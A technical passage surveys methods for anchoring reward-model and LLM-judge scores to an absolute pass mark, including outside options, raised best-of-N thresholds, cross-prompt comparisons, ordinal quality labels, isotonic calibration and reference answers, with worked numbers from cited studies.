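Suppose labellers choose output A 50% of the time, output B 10% of the time and reject both 40% of the time. A's reward is $\log(0.5/0.4) = 0.22$ and B's is $\log(0.1/0.4) = -1.39$, so A passes and B fails. Pairwise data would show only that labellers prefer A to B five times out of six, which fixes the difference between their rewards at 1.61. Rewards of 3.00 and 1.39 would fit that data equally well and make both outputs acceptable, while rewards of −1.00 and −2.61 would also fit it and make neither acceptable.

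The zero depends on the share of rejections, so changing that share moves it. If a developer discarded half of the rejections to balance the dataset, the shares would become 62.5%, 12.5% and 25%, and both rewards would rise by 0.69. Rho and Lee warn against rebalancing for this reason. HelpSteer2-Preference left out every pair that its annotators had rejected, which removed the reference point entirely.

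The value of rejecting can also differ between prompts. Rho and Lee expect people to be stricter about a factual question than about a creative request. If a limerick and an answer about a drug dose both have a reward of 0.5, labellers who saw either one alone would accept it about 62% of the time, but the dosage answer may have had to be much better to get that reward. A reward of zero therefore means "just acceptable for this prompt", and answers to different prompts can have the same reward but differ in quality.

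### False acceptances in the IMDB experiment

Rho and Lee tested the method on a narrow task with simulated labellers. They fine-tuned a very small language model, Gemma 3 270M, to write positive film reviews in the style of IMDB, then used negative reviews as prompts. A sentiment classifier scored each output from −1 to 1, and they counted any output above zero as acceptable. To imitate a labeller, they added noise to the scores of two outputs and to a score of zero, which stood for rejection, then recorded the highest of the three as the labeller's choice. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these choices.

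With ordinary best-of-N selection, the number of false acceptances, where the reward model scored the winning output above zero but the classifier scored it below zero, rose from 104 at N = 1 to 210 at N = 32. The average quality of the winners rose too. On most prompts, the extra candidates included better outputs, but on hard prompts they mainly gave the reward model more chances to accept an unacceptable one. If every candidate is unacceptable and each has an independent 5% chance of scoring above zero, at least one of 32 will pass 81% of the time.

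A threshold that suits a single output is therefore too low for the winner of a large batch. To raise it, Rho and Lee collected the scores of outputs for hard prompts, where the reward model accepted hardly anything. With $F(s)$ as the share of these scores that are no higher than $s$, the threshold $\tau_N$ for N candidates solves

$$F(\tau_N)^N = F(0)$$

The left side is the chance that all N candidates score below the new threshold, and the right side is the chance that a single candidate scores below zero. If 95% of single outputs score below zero, the threshold for 16 candidates is at the 99.7th percentile. In the experiment, the threshold was 0.60 for 16 candidates and 0.75 for 32.

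The system generated 16 candidates and stopped if the best one passed. Otherwise it generated 16 more and tried again.

| Method | False acceptances | Acceptable outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 32, threshold of zero | 210 | 74 |
| Up to two batches of 16, threshold of zero | 225 | 73 |
| Up to two batches of 16, raised thresholds | 63 | 548 |

Raising the thresholds cut false acceptances by 70%, but the system then rejected about a third of the acceptable winners, compared with about 5% before. That may be more worthwhile for a medical chatbot that can pass hard questions to a person than for a tool that suggests birthday messages, where it may be a bad trade. The learned zero did not reduce false acceptances on its own, but it let the system stop early, which cut the average running time by 22%.

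These results support raising the threshold with the number of candidates, but they don't show that the outside option was necessary. All three methods used the same anchored reward model, so Rho and Lee never compared it with a Bradley-Terry one. The simulated labellers also applied the same standard to every prompt, so the experiment didn't test the method's main feature, a standard that varies by prompt. An ordinary reward model with one well-chosen threshold might have done about as well on a task this uniform.

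The outside option is still attractive because it adds so little work for labellers, who read the same outputs as before and have one more answer to choose from. The anchor should also stay valid when the system changes, because it depends on the prompt and the labellers, not on which system wrote the outputs. The raised thresholds come from one system's scores on hard prompts, so a developer would have to recalculate them for the next system.

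A model given a "none" option may not learn to use it. *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (2026) tested Jev, a model built for fast choices from a list, on 100 arithmetic problems. When the list included the right answer, Jev chose it 99% of the time. When the right answer was missing, Jev chose "none" only 6% to 9% of the time, depending on the option's wording. Jev's scores still separated right answers from wrong ones well when it judged candidates one at a time, so a better score threshold looked more promising than better wording for the "none" option.

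### Comparing outputs for different prompts

Comparing answers to different prompts can put all the scores on one scale, but a constant shared by every score remains unknown, so the scores still can't be held to a pass mark. Sun and colleagues tested such comparisons with six language models from the Gemma and Llama families. They trained some reward models on 40,000 pairs of answers to the same prompt, and others on 40,000 pairs of answers drawn at random from the whole dataset. An existing reward model, with noise added to its choices, labelled the pairs in place of people. The reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs chose better answers in best-of-500 selection.

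The benefit here is surprising because best-of-N selection doesn't need scores that are comparable across prompts. Sun and colleagues attribute it to more accurate labels. Two random answers to different prompts usually differ more in quality than two answers to the same prompt, so a noisy labeller orders them correctly more often. If quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 among the answers to one prompt, and the prompts' averages are also normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a labeller with Bradley-Terry noise gets about 73% of same-prompt pairs and 78% of cross-prompt pairs right.

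Another experiment fits this explanation. When the same-prompt pairs consisted of the two middle-ranked answers out of ten, training on them often produced a reward model that was no help, and cross-prompt pairs made a large difference. When each pair consisted of the best and worst of ten, cross-prompt pairs were mostly unnecessary.

The experiment therefore shows that cross-prompt labels can contain more information about ranking, but it doesn't show that they fix grading. One test of that would be to choose the best answers from a whole collection and ask people whether the choice was good.

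Simulated labellers also make comparing answers across prompts look easier than it is. The stand-in reward model gives every answer a number, and two numbers are equally easy to compare whatever the prompts were. If that reward model had learned from same-prompt pairs, as most do, its prompt offsets would be partly arbitrary, and the new reward models would copy them. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) states that cross-prompt labels assume people judge every answer by a single value that means the same on every prompt. This is easier to believe for two prompts that differ by one word than for requests for a poem and a tax explanation. The paper acknowledges that what a reward model learns from one prompt may not transfer when the reward changes sharply between prompts.

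If people do judge by one scale, that scale doesn't depend on which system they're grading, so it should still apply to a new system as long as the reward model can still score the new outputs accurately.

Sun and colleagues also trained reward models whose scores seem to have a natural zero. They split each pair, labelled the winner 1 and the loser 0, and trained a classifier to predict the label from a single output. Its score is the log odds of winning, so zero means an even chance. This worked better than Bradley-Terry training only when about 10% or more of the labels were wrong. But the zero depends on the opposing answers, because the same output would win less often if a stronger system wrote them.

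### Training on ordered quality levels

Another approach is to label outputs directly as bad, normal or good. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that does this with a scale from 1 to 9. The model reads one output and assigns a probability to each digit. With $p_w$ and $p_l$ as these probabilities for the winner and loser of a preference pair, the chance that the winner scores higher is

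$$P = \sum_{s > t} p_w(s)\, p_l(t)$$

Training on preferences maximizes this quantity. That alone doesn't make the scale absolute, even though its nine points have names. A model that puts all its probability on 9 for the winner and 8 for the loser gets a perfect result, and so does a model that puts it all on 2 and 1.

The quality labels remove most of that freedom. Scores of 1 to 3 mean bad, 4 to 6 normal and 7 to 9 good, and training gives credit only for combinations that fit the labels. If both outputs are bad, scores of 9 and 8 get no credit, while 3 and 2 get full credit. When the outputs' labels differ, the final method gives credit to a wider range of combinations so that training keeps pushing the two scores apart.

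For general prompts, GPT-4o rated each output and the team converted the ratings into levels. For mathematics and coding problems, the team marked an output as bad if its answer was wrong. The table shows the results for a model with 32 billion parameters. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence in a quality level and how often that level is right.

| Training | Calibration error | RewardBench | Average of four ranking benchmarks |
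|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | – | – |
| Preferences only | 10.6% | 91.3 | 74.2 |
| Preferences and quality levels | 5.2% | 88.9 | 73.9 |

Adding the levels halved the calibration error and left average ranking almost unchanged, as we would expect if a missing reference point and weak ranking are separate failures. But GPT-4o also helped check the labels used to measure calibration, so some of the gain may come from learning GPT-4o's standards.

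Experts then picked 100 clearly good outputs and 100 clearly bad ones. The model trained only on preferences generally scored the good ones above 5 and the bad ones below, probably because the language model it was built from had already learned what digits and words like "good" mean. Training on levels moved the scores further apart, towards 7–9 for the good outputs and 1–3 for the bad ones. The test included no borderline outputs, to which a pass mark is difficult to apply.

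For role-playing conversations, six human experts supplied the levels. The test measured how often a reward model's top choice was not bad, using 500 questions with five to ten answers each. Random choice succeeded on 31.3% of questions, a Bradley-Terry model on 54.3%, and the model trained on levels on 59.3%. A Bradley-Terry model that used the levels to give some pairs more weight reached 55.7%, so the extra labels explain only part of the improvement. Even the best reward model put a bad answer first on about 41% of questions, and a system would have done better to reject those answers than to show them.

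Labelling every output is expensive, but chatbot users' replies provide similar information for free. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used the message a user sent after each answer as a sign of how good the answer was. Another language model sorted these messages into four levels: rejecting the answer, correcting it, engaging with it positively and expressing satisfaction. Most of the messages contained no clear feedback, but the team still collected about 186,000 labelled answers.

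Their reward model predicts, for each boundary between levels, the probability that the answer belongs above it. With the levels numbered 1 to 4 and $y$ as the level of the answer, the score is

$$R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)$$

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 2.7. Training doesn't assume that the levels are equally spaced, but the final score counts each step between them as one point.

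Peng and colleagues tested directly whether scores were comparable across prompts. Using 948 answers to different users, they measured how often a well-received answer outscored a badly received one. Their model did clearly better than several reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. This is probably the closest anyone has come to testing the diagnosis, but the comparison favored their model. Its training labels came from the same collection of conversations as the test labels, by much the same method, while the other models hadn't been trained on what these users tend to complain about. Training a Bradley-Terry model on the same conversations would show how much of the advantage comes from the anchor.

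The test also depends only on the order of the scores, so adding a point to all of them wouldn't change the result. The team separately reports a calibration error of 2.8%, which measures how well the gap between two answers' scores predicts which answer is better, not whether either score is right.

Levels taken from user feedback also include the users' mistakes. Some users complained when a chatbot rightly refused a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues found and corrected only about 572 of these labels, but the smaller of their two models preferred the proper refusal in 90.4% of test cases with the corrections and 28.5% without them. These levels may also drift as systems improve, because an answer that satisfied people a few years ago may disappoint them now. Levels based on written criteria should be steadier.

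### Calibrating finished scores

A calibration layer converts scores from a reward model or judge into expected human labels, without changing the model that produced them. A developer collects human labels for a sample of outputs, then fits a curve from scores to labels.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) uses isotonic regression, which fits the closest curve that never falls. Suppose a judge scores equal numbers of outputs 60, 70 and 80, and people accept 30%, 50% and 40% of them, respectively. A higher score shouldn't mean lower quality, so the method merges the last two groups and assigns 45% to both. The overall average stays at 40%, the same as in the labels.

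This gives scores a unit that people can understand. If system A's calibrated average is 0.70 and system B's is 0.60, A should produce acceptable outputs 10 percentage points more often. None of the other remedies shows as directly how much better one system is than another.

Calibration is less reliable for single outputs. It can't repair a wrong order within a prompt, and one curve for all prompts can't remove prompt offsets. If people accept 90% of tax answers that score 2 but only 30% of poems that score 2, a curve fitted to equal numbers of both will convert a 2 to 60%. That is right on average, but 30 points too low for the tax answers and 30 points too high for the poems. If the next test set contains mostly poems, 60% will be too high on average as well.

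A new system can also break the calibration. If it has learned to write padded answers that the judge overrates, a score of 80 will correspond to a worse answer than it did for the old system. *Causal Judge Evaluation* includes a test for whether the old curve still fits a new system or setting. If it doesn't, the developer needs labels from the new system to correct the curve.

Experiments on school essays provide good evidence that a model's scores can be too high or too low even when it ranks well. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that two language models whose scores correlated equally well with human marks could differ in severity by as much as 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Averaging repeated scores from one model made them steadier but no more accurate. Calibrating against a fairly small set of absolute labels, 30 to 100 essays marked by people, removed most of the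 error that calibration could remove.

The judge can change as well as the system it grades. In the same study, upgrading the judge to a newer model in the same family moved scores by up to 13% of the scale. A company that hosts a judge on its own servers may change the model without the developer noticing. Rescoring the same 20 essays caught four of five shifts, so it is a quick and useful check for anyone comparing scores from different years.

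### Comparing with reference outputs

AI judges tend to give high scores when they have nothing to compare an answer against. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judges rate answers to 5,000 prompts from 1 to 10. Answers marked as preferred often scored above 8, but the rejected answers scored only slightly lower. A pass mark of 6 would have passed most answers in both groups, even though the scale had fixed endpoints.

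One approach is to show the judge an example that already has a score. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes a method that adds such an example to the judge's instructions. The versions use a good answer, a bad answer, one of each, or an answer from a different category of prompt. The example may make the judge more consistent across answers, but its score comes from the same judge, so it can't reveal that the judge is too generous. A human-scored example could, but it would require a few human labels for each category.

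Developers can also choose one system as the reference and have a judge compare every other system's outputs with its outputs. This takes far fewer comparisons than testing every pair of systems. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) checks whether the ranking produced with a given reference system matches one based on all the pairs or on human judgments, and it recommends choosing a middling system as the reference.

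The Bradley-Terry formula shows why. Suppose two systems are 0.5 points apart. If the weaker one matches the reference, their win rates against it are 50% and 62%, a difference of about four standard errors with 500 prompts. If the weaker one is 4 points better than the reference, the win rates are 98.2% and 98.9%, a difference of only about one standard error.

A win rate against a reference system is still a relative result. Beating the reference 70% of the time doesn't show that an output is acceptable unless people have checked that the reference is. A developer could instead use one barely acceptable answer per prompt as the reference. This would serve much the same purpose as Rho and Lee's outside option and give labellers something concrete to compare with, but finding or writing an answer of the right quality for every prompt takes more work. The reference answers stay the same when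 the system changes, so beating them keeps the same meaning, but they become less useful as systems improve. Once nearly every output beats its reference, the developer needs harder references, and has to compare them with the old ones to keep results from different years on the same scale.
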